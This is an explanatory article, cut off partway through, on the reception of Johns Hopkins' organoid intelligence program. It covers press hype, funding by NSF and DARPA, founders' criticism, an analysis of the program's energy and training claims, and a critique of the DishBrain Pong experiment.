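# Criticism and reception of Thomas Hartung's organoid intelligence program

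## What did Hartung's group propose, and how did the press and organoid researchers react?

A brain organoid is a cluster of brain cells, at most a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from human stem cells. They usually make the stem cells from adult skin cells, then turn them into neurons and supporting cells called glia. These gather into a ball, connect to one another and fire electrical signals. Laboratories use brain organoids (also called neural organoids) to study how the brain develops, how genetic conditions disturb that development, and how drugs and poisons affect the brain. Organoid intelligence, or OI, is a program to make organoids learn, remember and eventually compute. Thomas Hartung and Lena Smirnova of Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore set it out with 19 coauthors in February 2023. The program has since received public funding, and some of the scientists who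 founded organoid research have criticized it.

Hartung, a pharmacologist and toxicologist, directs the university's Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing. His interest in organoids began with the need to test chemicals on something closer to a human brain than a rat's. In *My dream is for AI and brain organoids to explore each other's capabilities*, an interview with the science writer Liad Hollender for the publisher Frontiers, he said people used to ask him whether his organoids were thinking. He would answer that they were too tiny and, with no input or output, had nothing to think about. Later he began to wonder what would happen if he gave them both input and output.

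That idea led to an online workshop on 22–24 February 2022, funded by Hartung's center, the Johns Hopkins engineering school, a toxicology think-tank and Frontiers. The participants drew up a manifesto, which Hartung, Smirnova and colleagues (2023) published as *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence*. Its 43 signatories called on scientists to explore organoids as a way to understand the brain and as a new form of biocomputing, which uses living nerve cells to process information. They described the possible benefits as "world-changing" and the challenges as "daunting", and asked researchers to watch for any sign of consciousness in organoids and guard against it. The declaration also lists commercial interests. Hartung is an inventor on a Johns Hopkins patent for producing brain organoids, receives a share of the royalties and consults for AxoSim, which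 licenses the patent. Brett Kagan, another signatory, works for the Australian company Cortical Labs and holds shares in it.

### The program

The declaration and the full plan appeared on the same day, 28 February 2023, in the journal *Frontiers in Science*. *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023) first proposed larger organoids. Those from Hartung's center measured less than half a millimetre across and held fewer than 100,000 cells; the group wanted about 10 million. Organoids have no blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients can only seep in from the surface, to a depth of roughly 0.3 millimetres, and the core of a larger organoid gets too little of either. The group proposed building tiny microfluidic channels around and through the tissue to bring nutrients in, carry waste out and deliver chemical signals to chosen spots.

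The group was also developing a new kind of multielectrode array, the chip that both stimulates nerve cells and records from them. These arrays are normally flat and stiff, so a ball of tissue touches them only at one small patch. The group's soft shells fold themselves around the organoid, like the electrode cap that doctors put on a patient's scalp. The group also discussed slender probes inside the tissue and light-based methods that can read and trigger individual cells.

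The researchers would then train the organoid in a closed loop, in which the cells' activity changes the signals they receive next. They would send in a pattern of electrical or chemical stimulation, record the response, return feedback and repeat the cycle, then look for changes in the cells' connections and firing. Under the proposal, an organoid has learned if it shows a particular response to a particular stimulus more often and retains that response. Machine-learning software would decode the recordings, which would be far too large for anyone to read by eye.

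In the later stages, the group imagined connecting organoids to cameras and other sensors, to output devices, to organoids of sense organs such as the retina, and finally to one another. Under an approach the group calls embedded ethics, ethicists would take part in planning from the start, raise problems early, and bring in members of the public.

Very little of this existed in early 2023. Smirnova and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet reported a relevant attempt to use brain organoids as learning systems. The closest precedent they could cite was DishBrain, a Cortical Labs system in which a flat culture of nerve cells, not an organoid, controlled a paddle in a simplified game of Pong. Kagan, who led that work, is a coauthor of the OI paper, which helps explain why so many reporters treated the two projects as one.

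### What happened to the caveats

The publisher's news item presented the plan more confidently than the paper did. In the paper's introduction, Hartung's group wrote of "the potential for unprecedented advances" in speed, processing power, data efficiency and storage, but added that realizing the potential of biocomputing "has proved challenging" and that most of the research is in its infancy. The news item, Hollender (2023), *Scientists unveil plan to create biocomputers powered by human brain cells*, describes such advances as something the field "promises" and the plan as "a revolutionary path to drive computing forward".

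The publicity is only partly to blame, because the paper also has bold passages where a hurried reporter will look first. The subtitle contains the phrase "intelligence-in-a-dish". The first key point is that biological computing "could be faster, more efficient, and more powerful" than silicon and AI, and in the abstract the authors anticipate faster decision-making and better energy efficiency from OI systems. The qualifications come later, in the body of the text, where the authors write that words such as "intelligence" and "consciousness" cannot transfer directly to simple cell cultures, and that the comparisons between brains and supercomputers only illustrate how efficient the human brain is, since a real OI system would have very different power needs.

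Some press coverage dropped that second qualification. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* reported that the Johns Hopkins data suggested biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by "1 million to 10 billion times". The article took the paper's ratios between brains and machines and presented them as a forecast for a technology that nobody has built. The Star's *Forget AI, organoid intelligence could take computing to the next level* (2023) went further, predicting lab-grown entities with memory and a genuine capacity to learn "in the relatively near future".

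In interviews, Hartung's claims were usually more cautious than those in the material published about his program. He told Frontiers that OI was still in its infancy and far from its full potential, and he put computing last of its three uses, after basic neuroscience and the testing of drugs and chemicals. He thought it was nearly possible to test whether a pesticide worsens an organoid's memory. When Fierce Biotech, in its article *Neuron, meet silicon*, raised the idea of running a laptop on a brain, he answered, "That's not going to happen." Smirnova told the same outlet that she aimed to replace animal tests that are too expensive and too inaccurate to cover most of the chemicals around us. The team expected to have a reproducible system for modelling learning within one to two years.

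Hartung also set a low bar for success. In the Frontiers interview, he said that repeating the Pong result with organoids would already fulfil "what we call OI". The term "organoid intelligence" can therefore mean either a modest laboratory result that might be a year or two away or a new class of computer that might never arrive. Much of the later dispute comes from this ambiguity.

### The first coverage

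The story spread quickly on general news sites. CBS News' *'Organoid intelligence' could create brain cell-powered computers* opened by comparing the idea to science fiction, then reported that the researchers had a plan to achieve it. In Australia, Cosmos' *After Dishbrain, scientists now show how to create 'biocomputers'* tied the story to a local company. It quoted Hartung as saying that a culture might at some point be "sentient", by which he meant that it can sense its environment, not that it can feel.

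Newspapers were less interested than the online headlines suggest. Brigitte Nerlich (2024) searched the Nexis news database for *Organoid Intelligence*, a University of Nottingham blog post, and found 27 newspaper items by October 2024. Five were in the *Financial Times*, and none were in *The Times* or *The Guardian*. Her count leaves out broadcasters and other media, so it understates how many people came across the idea. Nerlich saw nothing "spectacularly overblown" in the discussion, though she thought the "dish" metaphor was risky because it conjures up science-fiction visions. She also quoted a *Mail Online* headline about whether a machine with a human brain was on the brink of creation.

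On the day of publication, Live Science's *Lab-grown minibrains will be used as 'biological hardware' to create new biocomputers* (2023) quoted Hank Greely, a Stanford professor of law and genetics who works on the ethics of the biosciences. Greely found it plausible that a human neural organoid could one day act like a brain and have some intelligence, but he objected to the idea that adding neurons would be enough. He said that a million cut stones in a pile do not make Chartres Cathedral, and that organoids lack the architecture, the range of cell types and the constant interaction with a body that make a brain.

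The best-known dismissal came from Madeline Lancaster, who told the *Financial Times* that the plan was "very much science fiction" (Cookson, 2023, *Scientists target 'biocomputing' breakthrough with use of human brain cells*). Her opinion carries unusual weight because hardly anyone has more experience with organoids. She came upon brain organoids by chance in 2010, when she was a new postdoctoral researcher in Vienna screening genes in mouse neural stem cells (Radiolab, 2026). She and her colleagues described the first human ones in 2013.

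Smirnova and colleagues listed most of the hurdles between the organoids of 2023 and the plan. Organoids had no working blood supply and did not reproduce the brain's division into regions or the complex circuits needed for higher functions. Each electrode in existing interfaces picked up many cells without distinguishing them, and when researchers sent a signal in, they largely did not know how many cells it reached. Lancaster and Smirnova's group mostly agreed on the state of the science. They disagreed about whether a plan with so many unsolved problems was a research program or a wish, and no experiment could settle that in 2023.

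Fierce Biotech's article on Hartung's plan included criticism of a different project, Cortical Labs' DishBrain. In a letter replying to Cortical Labs, published in *Neuron* on 1 March 2023, researchers objected to the words "sentience" and "intelligence" in the DishBrain paper and questioned the strength of its results. The article reported the letter under a heading about the challenges facing the field, but the researchers did not assess the Johns Hopkins program in it.

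### Public money

Nine months after the paper, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted the term in a funding call named Biocomputing through EnGINeering Organoid Intelligence, which opened on 16 November 2023. HigherGov's *Emerging Frontiers in Research and Innovation (EFRI)* (2023) gives the call's budget as $30 million. According to the NSF, each award was to provide up to $2 million over four years.

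By the time the NSF announced seven awards, worth $14 million together, the term "organoid intelligence" already covered work that had little to do with training brain tissue. The University of Notre Dame plans to build computing networks from heart muscle cells, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology plans to use engineered gene circuits to make liver organoids that adapt to toxins. None of the awards went to Johns Hopkins. An assistant director at the agency also presented the benefits as certain, saying that the investment "will lead to biological computing with superior power and efficiency".

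More grants came in 2025. Johns Hopkins received just under $2 million under the program in August, as HigherGov (2025) records. Boise State University's *Researchers awarded $2 million grant to advance organoid intelligence research* (2025) describes a project to wrap a ball of living cells in a ribbon of electrodes. A team at UC Santa Cruz (2025) won $1.9 million from the NSF to test whether organoids can learn from feedback and solve tasks in real time, and to develop benchmarks for organoid intelligence. Such benchmarks would be useful because researchers cannot yet settle whether their cultures learn.

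The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, followed in May 2026 with its own program. DARPA's *O-Circuit* (2026) is meant to produce "biological processing units" that learn and compute on very little energy, for places where soldiers lack a reliable power supply. The solicitation, DARPA's *Organoid Cytomorphic Intelligence Resulting from Convergent Understanding and Information Transfer (O-Circuit)* (2026), offers $36 million for about five to seven awards over 32 months. One group of teams will train cultures on a video game similar to *Ms. Pac-Man*. The other will connect cultures to biological smell sensors and use them to steer a drone towards the source of a chemical.

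DARPA takes a fairly sober view of the evidence. Its staff wrote in the solicitation that nerve-cell cultures had so far managed only relatively simple tasks and did not retain their performance over time. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026) accordingly sets a low first target of 2,200 points with 24 hours of memory. Random play earns about 310 points and an average person with two hours' training about 16,000, so the target is about 12 percent of the way from chance to an ordinary human player. Teams must also supply data showing that the living cells, not the electronics around them, generate the output. The energy target is more generous because it counts only the nutrients the cells consume, not the energy used by the incubators and electronics that keep them alive and connected. Asked whether the program was heading towards an isolated brain in a bioreactor, the agency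 replied that it "does not seek to build a brain".

### The founders object

By the time DARPA published its call, several of the people who built organoid research had publicly expressed their displeasure. In *The New York Times* of 6 November 2025, Carl Zimmer (2025) quoted Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who joins organoids together to model brain circuits. "The P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done," Pașca said, and he called it "ludicrous" to attribute intelligence to cells in a dish. The article's criticism was aimed at start-ups, including a Baltimore firm that claims to be building "a new computing life form", and it does not mention Hartung. But Pașca's second remark applies to anyone who uses the phrase "organoid intelligence", which Hartung's group coined.

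A few days later Pașca hosted a meeting on the ethics of the field at Asilomar in California, which the 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) dates to 10–12 November. The medical news site STAT sent Megan Molteni. According to her report, *Why 'organoid intelligence' is causing a stir among scientists* (2025), scientists at the meeting feared that biocomputing firms' claims, and terms like "organoid intelligence" itself, could cause a backlash. The article, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire* (2025), opens in Smirnova's laboratory. Molteni credited the Johns Hopkins group with a result earlier that year, in which organoids did things that resembled the biological building blocks of learning and memory. She also wrote of "widespread skepticism"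 about biocomputing, and called the money flowing into it "a rather unwelcome development" for the scientists who had first grown brain organoids to study psychiatric and developmental disorders.

Their worry makes sense because a backlash could threaten their research. Pașca's laboratory used organoids to find a drug for Timothy syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes a form of autism, and in late 2025 he expected to treat a first patient early the next year. Such work depends on people donating cells and on the public accepting that the tissue in the dish is not a person. Molteni noted that organoids also fall outside the existing rules for research on humans and animals. New rules have yet to be written, and lawmakers who have read about thinking computers made of human brain might write harsh ones. These concerns are a forecast about public opinion, and the founders have not shown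 that a backlash has begun. A backlash also wouldn't be evidence about whether organoids can learn, because accurate claims could alarm people too.

The term continued to spread despite the warnings. In July 2026, *Computing inspired by the brain* (Brown and Varghese, 2026), a review in *Nature Computational Science*, presented organoid intelligence (OI) as the next frontier after chips that imitate neurons. *Wired* then made biological computers its August cover story. The writer, Claire L. Evans, had visited Hartung's laboratory in January. In a newsletter about the reporting, she called OI a "buzzy initiative" and wondered whether living networks could be the future of computing. On the point that troubled the founders most, she wrote that every researcher she interviewed had insisted that organoids are not brains and are a long way from consciousness, though almost all of them said "mini-brain"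 in casual conversation. When Longreads recommended her article, it told readers that scientists were growing "miniature human brains" in laboratories around the world. It also quoted her as saying that the existing machines are, for now, used mostly by researchers who want to work with neurons without the tedium of keeping them alive.

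## Could brain organoids compute usefully?

Hartung's group based its hopes for computing on a comparison between human brains and computers near the start of the 2023 paper.

### The energy argument

Smirnova and colleagues compared the brain with Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Frontier performed about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, and drew 21 megawatts. They estimated that a brain works at roughly the same speed on about 20 watts, around a millionth of the power. They also compared how many examples people and machines need in order to learn. People learn a simple "same or different" task from about ten examples, while in 2018 ten million were still too few for a machine, a difference of more than a millionfold.

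The authors multiplied the two factors and concluded that a machine needs 10¹⁰ times as much energy to learn a new task, but 10⁶ times 10⁶ is 10¹². One can reach 10¹⁰ by dividing the million watts of a typical training cluster by the 100 watts of a whole human body, which gives 10⁴, and multiplying that by the data advantage. The authors do not say whether they did this. Their result understates the energy difference that their own factors imply.

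A more serious problem is the multiplication itself. The energy needed to learn something is the power drawn, times the time spent on each example, times the number of examples. The two advantages therefore multiply only if people and machines spend equally long on each example, a condition the authors state but do not defend. Their own illustration does not meet it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, trained for four weeks on 160,000 games. They estimate that a person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to get through as many, so the machine was over 2,000 times faster.

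The authors also put AlphaGo's training energy at about 4 × 10¹⁰ joules, which they say would keep an active adult alive for a decade. If a strong player needs ten years to reach professional level, the player and the program have used about the same amount of energy. Counting only the energy used by the player's brain for five hours a day makes the person about 30 times more efficient. That is a real advantage, and the player also learned many other things in those ten years, but it is far smaller than a factor of ten billion.

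The paper also claimed that high energy consumption prevents AI from matching people at complex tasks such as driving. By 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several US cities, and the company's published safety analyses had found that they had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars still make mistakes that a person would probably avoid. Waymo has recalled its software more than once to correct such mistakes, but those recalls did not concern electricity use.

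All these figures describe whole brains. The Johns Hopkins organoids were about one three-millionth the size of a brain, and the authors estimated that each could in theory store 800 megabytes, roughly their figure for the brain's storage divided by three million. Dividing the brain's speed and power use by the same number gives an organoid about 0.3 trillion operations a second on 7 microwatts. An ordinary laptop's graphics chip is faster, even though the estimate generously assumes that a ball of immature tissue is as well organized as the same volume of brain.

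The 7 microwatts would power only the cells. An organoid also needs an incubator, pumps, amplifiers and a computer to decode its signals. If this equipment drew 100 watts for each organoid, it would use about 14 million times as much power as the tissue, erasing the millionfold advantage. Sharing equipment among many organoids would help, as would growing larger ones. Smirnova and colleagues warned that modern cell culture has a large energy footprint relative to the tiny organoids in it. Spichak (2026) was less careful, writing in *Biocomputing* that biocomputers are "still more efficient than any supercomputer" while conceding that exact measures are scarce and supporting the claim with an estimate for a brain.

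### Growing the tissue and keeping it alive

Progress from fewer than 100,000 cells per organoid towards the group's target of 10 million looks slow. In *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence* (2025), Michael Nestor, who works with organoids at the company Autica Bio, and Richard Wilson, a philosopher at Towson University, wrote that organoids usually have 100,000 to 200,000 neurons, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. But by 2023 other laboratories had already grown organoids three to five millimetres across, several times the diameter of the Johns Hopkins ones, so size alone is not the main obstacle.

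Supplying oxygen is harder. At the cell density of the group's existing organoids, 10 million cells would form a ball about 2.3 millimetres across. Oxygen reaches only about 0.3 millimetres into the tissue, so roughly 40 percent of it would lie too deep to survive. The plan therefore depends on the microfluidic channels or some other substitute for blood vessels. Nestor and Wilson accept that progress on blood supply may ease this limit, but they doubt that more cells would help much, because even the best methods produce networks whose layout is partly random. In their view, organoids are no better than well-prepared rodent brain tissue in how their cells connect or how those connections change.

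The random layout also means that no two organoids behave alike, so users have to find out how each one responds, which they don't have to do with identical mass-produced processors. Some laboratories have kept organoids for more than a year, but their working life on a computing platform is shorter. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025), in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, worked remotely with organoids kept by the Swiss company FinalSpark, which stay electrically active for up to about 100 days under favourable conditions. Whatever an organoid has learned is lost when it dies, because nobody knows how to copy the connections in living tissue the way a trained program can be copied.

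To sum up their doubts about scaling, Nestor and Wilson offer the drug industry as a "cautionary thought experiment" for anyone who expects organoids to improve as computer chips did. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards) is the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market has doubled about every nine years since 1950, despite enormous advances in science. New drugs have to beat good existing ones, safety standards have risen, and compounds that work in simple laboratory models often fail in the more complicated human body.

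The analogy with drug development partly holds, because organoids would have to beat silicon, which keeps improving, just as a new drug has to beat existing ones. Biological variation would also make each step less predictable than in chip manufacture. But much of the rising cost of drugs comes from long trials in patients, which an organoid computer would not need. Many drugs also fail because their effects in the human body are hard to predict, which would not be a problem for an organoid computer. Some biological technologies have improved very quickly. For years, the cost of reading DNA fell faster than the cost of computing. Eroom's law is a good reason not to assume that organoids will follow Moore's law, but it is not a reason to expect them to get worse. The specific problems of oxygen, variation and lifespan are stronger arguments against organoid computing.

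### Nobody knows how to train them

Even a large, healthy and long-lived organoid would be useless as a computer unless someone could train it. Engineers usually train artificial neural networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. This requires access to every connection, but researchers cannot read or set the strength of every synapse in an organoid. Smirnova and colleagues wrote that it would be "impossible" to apply the standard procedures for supervised learning, and pointed instead to reinforcement learning, in which the system receives feedback only on how well it did. That leaves open what feedback would act as reward or punishment for an organoid. The tissue also keeps growing and firing on its own, though Smirnova and colleagues hypothesized that memories might stay stable while the connections change.

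Fred Jordan, a co-founder of FinalSpark, also told Spichak that training is the biggest challenge in biocomputing.

Stimulation can even make an organoid less responsive. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) placed three organoids on arrays of 4,096 electrodes. They gave two of them ten pulses a day on days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and left the third unstimulated until day 7. That day, the third organoid responded across about 93 percent of its array, while the other two responded across only about 10 percent of theirs. All three were the same age, so age cannot explain the difference. The two repeatedly stimulated organoids still reacted strongly to the first pulse of the day, but their responses then weakened.

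The experiment had only one control organoid, so ordinary variation could explain part of the result. The researchers also gave the organoids no task or feedback, so they were not testing whether organoids could be taught. Weakening responses to a repeated signal can be a simple form of learning, as when animals stop reacting to a harmless noise. The finding is still a problem for anyone designing a computer, because training requires sending in signals repeatedly. Each pulse also set off a nearly simultaneous burst across the whole network. The researchers detected no signal travelling outward from the electrodes, so they could not apply their planned measures of how far information spreads.

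UC Santa Cruz (2026) announced in February that its researchers had trained organoids on the "cart-pole" problem, a standard engineering test in which a controller keeps a hinged pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. The university called this the first rigorous demonstration of goal-directed learning in brain organoids. Hartung's program needs closed-loop results of this kind, and this one means that the training problem is not hopeless. But very simple conventional software also balances the pole well, and three months later DARPA's staff still regarded it as an unsolved problem that nerve-cell cultures do not retain their performance.

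### The building blocks of learning

The Johns Hopkins group's own main result is a 2025 paper, *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, by Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues, with Smirnova and Hartung as senior authors. They examined whether organoids have the machinery that brains use to learn. The team grew organoids for up to 14 weeks and found that the cells formed synapses and switched on genes that brains use when they store memories. Drugs also had the expected effects. For example, blocking the receptors for glutamate, the main chemical that excites neurons, abolished the network's bursts of firing.

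The researchers then tried to change the connections with electricity. They placed four or five organoids in each of ten wells and chose one neuron per well as the target. Each well received four rounds, 13 minutes apart, of theta-burst stimulation, a rapid pattern of pulses that neuroscientists use to strengthen synapses. Seven wells responded more strongly than a comparison well whose glutamate receptors the team had blocked. The other three, which had been less active from the start, did not respond. In the seven wells that responded, the connected network included more electrodes immediately after stimulation.

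The lasting effects were small. Between one and three hours later, the team found no significant change in the network's connectivity and no consistent change in its overall firing. Some individual units (signals that software attributes to single neurons) did fire persistently more or less than before, for up to three hours. Across the seven wells, 51 of about 740 units changed in this way, or roughly 7 percent. In a recording without stimulation, one unit in 40 changed, or 2.5 percent. That control is thin. If the true rate without stimulation were also 7 percent, a sample of 40 would still contain one changed unit or none about one time in five. (Two columns in the authors' table of units are each off by ten, which makes little difference to the total.)

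The short-term response is therefore well supported, but the long-term one needs a larger control. The organoids were given no task and no feedback on performance. The paper's phrase "building blocks" is accurate, because organoids need synapses that can change in order to learn, but having such synapses does not show that they have learned anything.

### How much does the software do?

Other teams have gone straight to computing tasks. The first well-known example was Brainoware, which researchers at Indiana University and elsewhere published in December 2023. Cincinnati Children's, a hospital whose experts took part, reported in *Brain Organoids Power New Wave of Computer Science Innovation* (2023) that the team had connected organoid tissue to a chip and trained the system to tell human speakers apart. The team used reservoir computing, in which researchers send a signal into a complicated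 system, the reservoir, and train only a simple program that reads its reactions. The reservoir can be any material, living or not, whose reactions are varied and repeatable enough. Alam El Din and colleagues noted that Brainoware's tissue also changed, and they counted this as a form of unsupervised learning, meaning learning without anyone supplying the right answers. Even so, a correct answer from such a system always depends partly on the trained program.

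The same question applies to the Braille study of October 2026, the most widely reported organoid result of that autumn. At the University of Bristol, Liu and colleagues slid a touch sensor over each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings. They divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and summarized each in four numbers, such as how much contact it registered and when the contact peaked. These numbers set the strength and timing of electrical pulses at eight electrodes beneath an organoid. The researchers then counted the spikes at each electrode over the next half-second and gave the eight totals to a support vector machine, a standard program that learns to sort data into categories.

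The program identified the letter about 61 percent of the time from a single organoid. Random guessing would succeed less than 4 percent of the time, so the spikes carried information about the letters. The program's accuracy was 59, 62 and 67 percent with three organoids separately, and 83 percent with all three together. The publisher's announcement, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), sensibly put "reading" in quotation marks.

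Only the support vector machine was trained to recognize letters, and the organoids received no feedback. According to Ferreira (2026), in *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough*, lead author Tianyi Liu stressed in an interview that the experiment does not prove that the organoids learned Braille or changed permanently. The tissue also could not add information about a letter that the pulses did not already contain, so a good enough program that read the 32 pulse settings directly should do at least as well. The 2025 preprint gives no accuracy for such a program. Some of the spikes may simply reflect the input, since the number of spikes rose almost in line with the number of pulses. But the organoids did more than pass the signal along, because a stronger touch in one region did not always produce a stronger response at the matching electrode.

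Using three organoids may also improve results simply because it gives the program 24 numbers instead of eight. As Liu and colleagues pointed out, extra dimensions tend to make categories easier to separate. Liu hypothesizes that each organoid responds a little differently, as three people looking at one object notice different details, but she told Ferreira that the team does not know the exact mechanism. Recording from 24 electrodes on one organoid, or giving one organoid the same letter three times, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

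One comparison in the published study favours the organoids. Zhang (2026) explained in *三个人脑类器官协同“读懂”盲文字母*, a Chinese newspaper report on the study, that the team added noise to the Braille signals and had the same program decode them with and without the organoids. Noise did more damage without the organoids, which suggests that the tissue can act as a useful filter. The result would mean more if the organoids, which need feeding and die after 100 days, also beat ordinary noise-reducing software.

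### What the proponents expect now

Hartung has lowered his expectations for computing. He told Spichak that a learning biocomputer might need several years of training, much as a person does, and that this will limit its applications. Even three years would be more than ten times the working life of a FinalSpark organoid. Such long training is also hard to reconcile with the faster decision-making hoped for in the 2023 paper, at least for tasks that can't wait years.

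His colleagues in industry remain more optimistic. Kagan argues that biological networks handle noisy, chaotic data better than AI does and learn from far fewer examples. Learning from fewer examples is the data half of the 2023 argument, and it is more promising than the energy half, because a system that learned from ten examples would be valuable even if it used a lot of electricity. No experiment described here has shown an organoid doing this. Jordan made the fairly modest prediction that in ten years biocomputers will be "way more useful than quantum computers today".

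Hartung now also thinks the work could help engineers develop neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips that imitate the brain. Liu and colleagues note that such chips, including IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, already run on milliwatts, but the projected power rises to kilowatts or even megawatts as designers approach the complexity of the cortex. If organoids revealed how living networks learn with so little energy, engineers could build the principle into silicon, and the organoid's short life would matter much less. This is a more plausible aim than a computer made of tissue. However, engineers would have to learn something from organoids that they could not learn from rodent brain tissue, which Nestor and Wilson consider at least as good for studying how connections change.

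Meanwhile, the group continues to pursue the use that Hartung had always ranked above computing. *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids* (Mohapatra, Alam El Din and colleagues, 2026), a review that he and Smirnova coauthored, examines the barriers to using organoids to identify chemicals that harm learning and memory. An organoid can serve this purpose without outperforming a computer, as long as it learns a little, reliably enough for researchers to notice when a chemical impairs its learning.

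## How far does the DishBrain experiment support organoid intelligence?

Hartung was referring to DishBrain when he told Fierce Biotech that there was "pretty good evidence" that a system of nerve cells can learn. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues had described DishBrain in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* in October 2022, four months before the OI paper appeared.

### How the cells controlled the paddle

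The team used nerve cells from the cortex of mouse embryos and others they had grown from human stem cells. They spread up to a million cells in a flat layer on a multielectrode array, which has about 26,000 electrodes in eight square millimetres. Their software could record from 1,024 electrodes at a time but could use only eight to send the cells the ball's position.

Each of the eight electrodes stood for a different position of the ball relative to the paddle. The pulse rate indicated distance, rising from 4 pulses a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it reached the paddle's side. Every hundredth of a second, the software counted the spikes in two other groups of areas on the chip. It moved the paddle up if one group was more active and down if the other was. The team had fixed these areas in advance, regardless of the connections each culture had formed. Few cultures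 fire evenly, so the software also adjusted each group's activity towards a common rate to prevent a lopsided culture from sending the paddle off in one direction.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of stronger pulses at random places and times. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction. This feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper. According to the theory, living systems act in ways that keep what they sense predictable. The cells should therefore shift towards activity that avoids the random pulses, which in this game means hitting the ball.

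The experiment does not establish that this is why the cells changed. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, said in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* that the neurons might have been responding to some other aspect of the signals. The pulses after a miss also had twice the voltage of those after a hit, came at a twentieth of the rate and lasted 40 times as long.

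### How much they improved

Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the team compared the first five minutes with the last 15. They ran 101 sessions with nine mouse cultures and 138 with 11 human cultures. They also ran 160 control sessions, using chips that held only nutrient liquid, living cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, and a simulation that moved the paddle at random. Only the cultures that received signals and feedback while playing lengthened their rallies over the session. In the last 15 minutes, these cultures, both mouse and human, had longer rallies than every control.

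The gains were small. The Cognitive Wonderland blog article *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* gives approximate values from the DishBrain paper's charts. The average rally grew from 0.7–0.9 hits to 1.0–1.1. The paddle missed the first ball 50 to 55 percent of the time by chance, and 48 to 50 percent of the time after the cells had learned. According to the article, the task needs only one rule, to move towards the side the signal comes from, and the ball seems slow enough that a player following this rule would never miss.

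Some of the detailed results are weaker than the headline result. The human cultures began worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was catching up. Even at the end, they did not have significantly more long rallies than chips with no cells. The p-value for the human cells' longer rallies, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, is what a standard test gives if one treats all 138 sessions as independent. But each culture contributed about a dozen sessions on average, so the p-value greatly exaggerates the certainty of the result.

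A second experiment, with 486 sessions, is better evidence that the feedback mattered. Some cultures received the usual feedback. For others, the team replaced the random pulses with silence and dropped the burst after a hit. A third set received no feedback, and the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session.

However, those cultures also received strong random pulses that the others never got, and electrical stimulation can change a network whether or not it carries useful information. A stricter control would give each culture the feedback recorded from another culture's game, so that it received the same kind of pulses but they were unrelated to its own performance. Kagan and colleagues acknowledged that the stimulation differed between conditions and suggested testing stimulation that was independent of the game.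 The cells probably did learn a little, but the experiment could not fully separate learning from other effects of the pulses.

### From a flat layer to an organoid

Smirnova and colleagues described DishBrain as a proof of concept, but wrote that monolayer cultures "poorly replicate the complexity of the in vivo brain". They saw this as a reason for optimism about organoids, which have more densely packed cells, insulated nerve fibres and a structure closer to the brain's. Their argument is that if a flat layer can learn, a three-dimensional culture can probably learn more.

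DishBrain provides no evidence for that last step, because the team never compared simpler tissue with more complex tissue. In their pilot studies, performance improved when they gave the cells more detailed information about the ball. A flat layer also has a practical advantage on a flat chip, since all its cells lie close to the electrodes. This helps because the cultures needed fairly even activity in the areas that moved the paddle up and down, and beyond a certain imbalance none did better than the controls. The soft electrode shells that Hartung's group is developing might give organoids the same advantage, but nobody had used one to run Pong when he cited DishBrain as evidence.

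The cultures improved within a session, but Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one day to the next and wrote that the cells seemed to relearn the game each time. They thought this unsurprising, because cortical cells are not specialized for long-term memory. The result is awkward for Hartung, though, because the OI paper's definition of learning includes retention. An organoid that repeated the Pong result but forgot the game overnight would meet the standard for OI that Hartung gave Hollender, but arguably not the one in the paper.

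By the easier standard, OI may already exist, because UC Santa Cruz's organoids learned to balance a pole, a task comparable to DishBrain's. A reader who works in the field commented under the Cognitive Wonderland article that the Santa Cruz team had also separated training from performance in time, so the training pulses could not have directly driven the balancing. If so, the organoid experiment avoids one of DishBrain's main weaknesses, and Hartung's program has better support now than when he proposed it.

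The endorsement of DishBrain in the OI paper by Smirnova and colleagues was not independent. Kagan coauthored both papers, and Friston, who had helped to write the DishBrain paper, was one of the OI paper's two reviewers. Friston was a natural choice as an expert on the theory, and the journal disclosed his role on the paper's first page. But he was not well placed to ask whether his own experiment was a strong enough foundation for a new field. The OI paper also singles out his free energy principle as the most notable attempt to unify theories of how neural systems learn.

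### The letter in *Neuron*

People with no stake in DishBrain were harsher. The day after the OI paper appeared, *Neuron* published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter from 30 researchers. Two of them wrote it, and the rest commented on the draft and signed it, according to their declaration of interests. They objected to the DishBrain paper's conclusion that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior".

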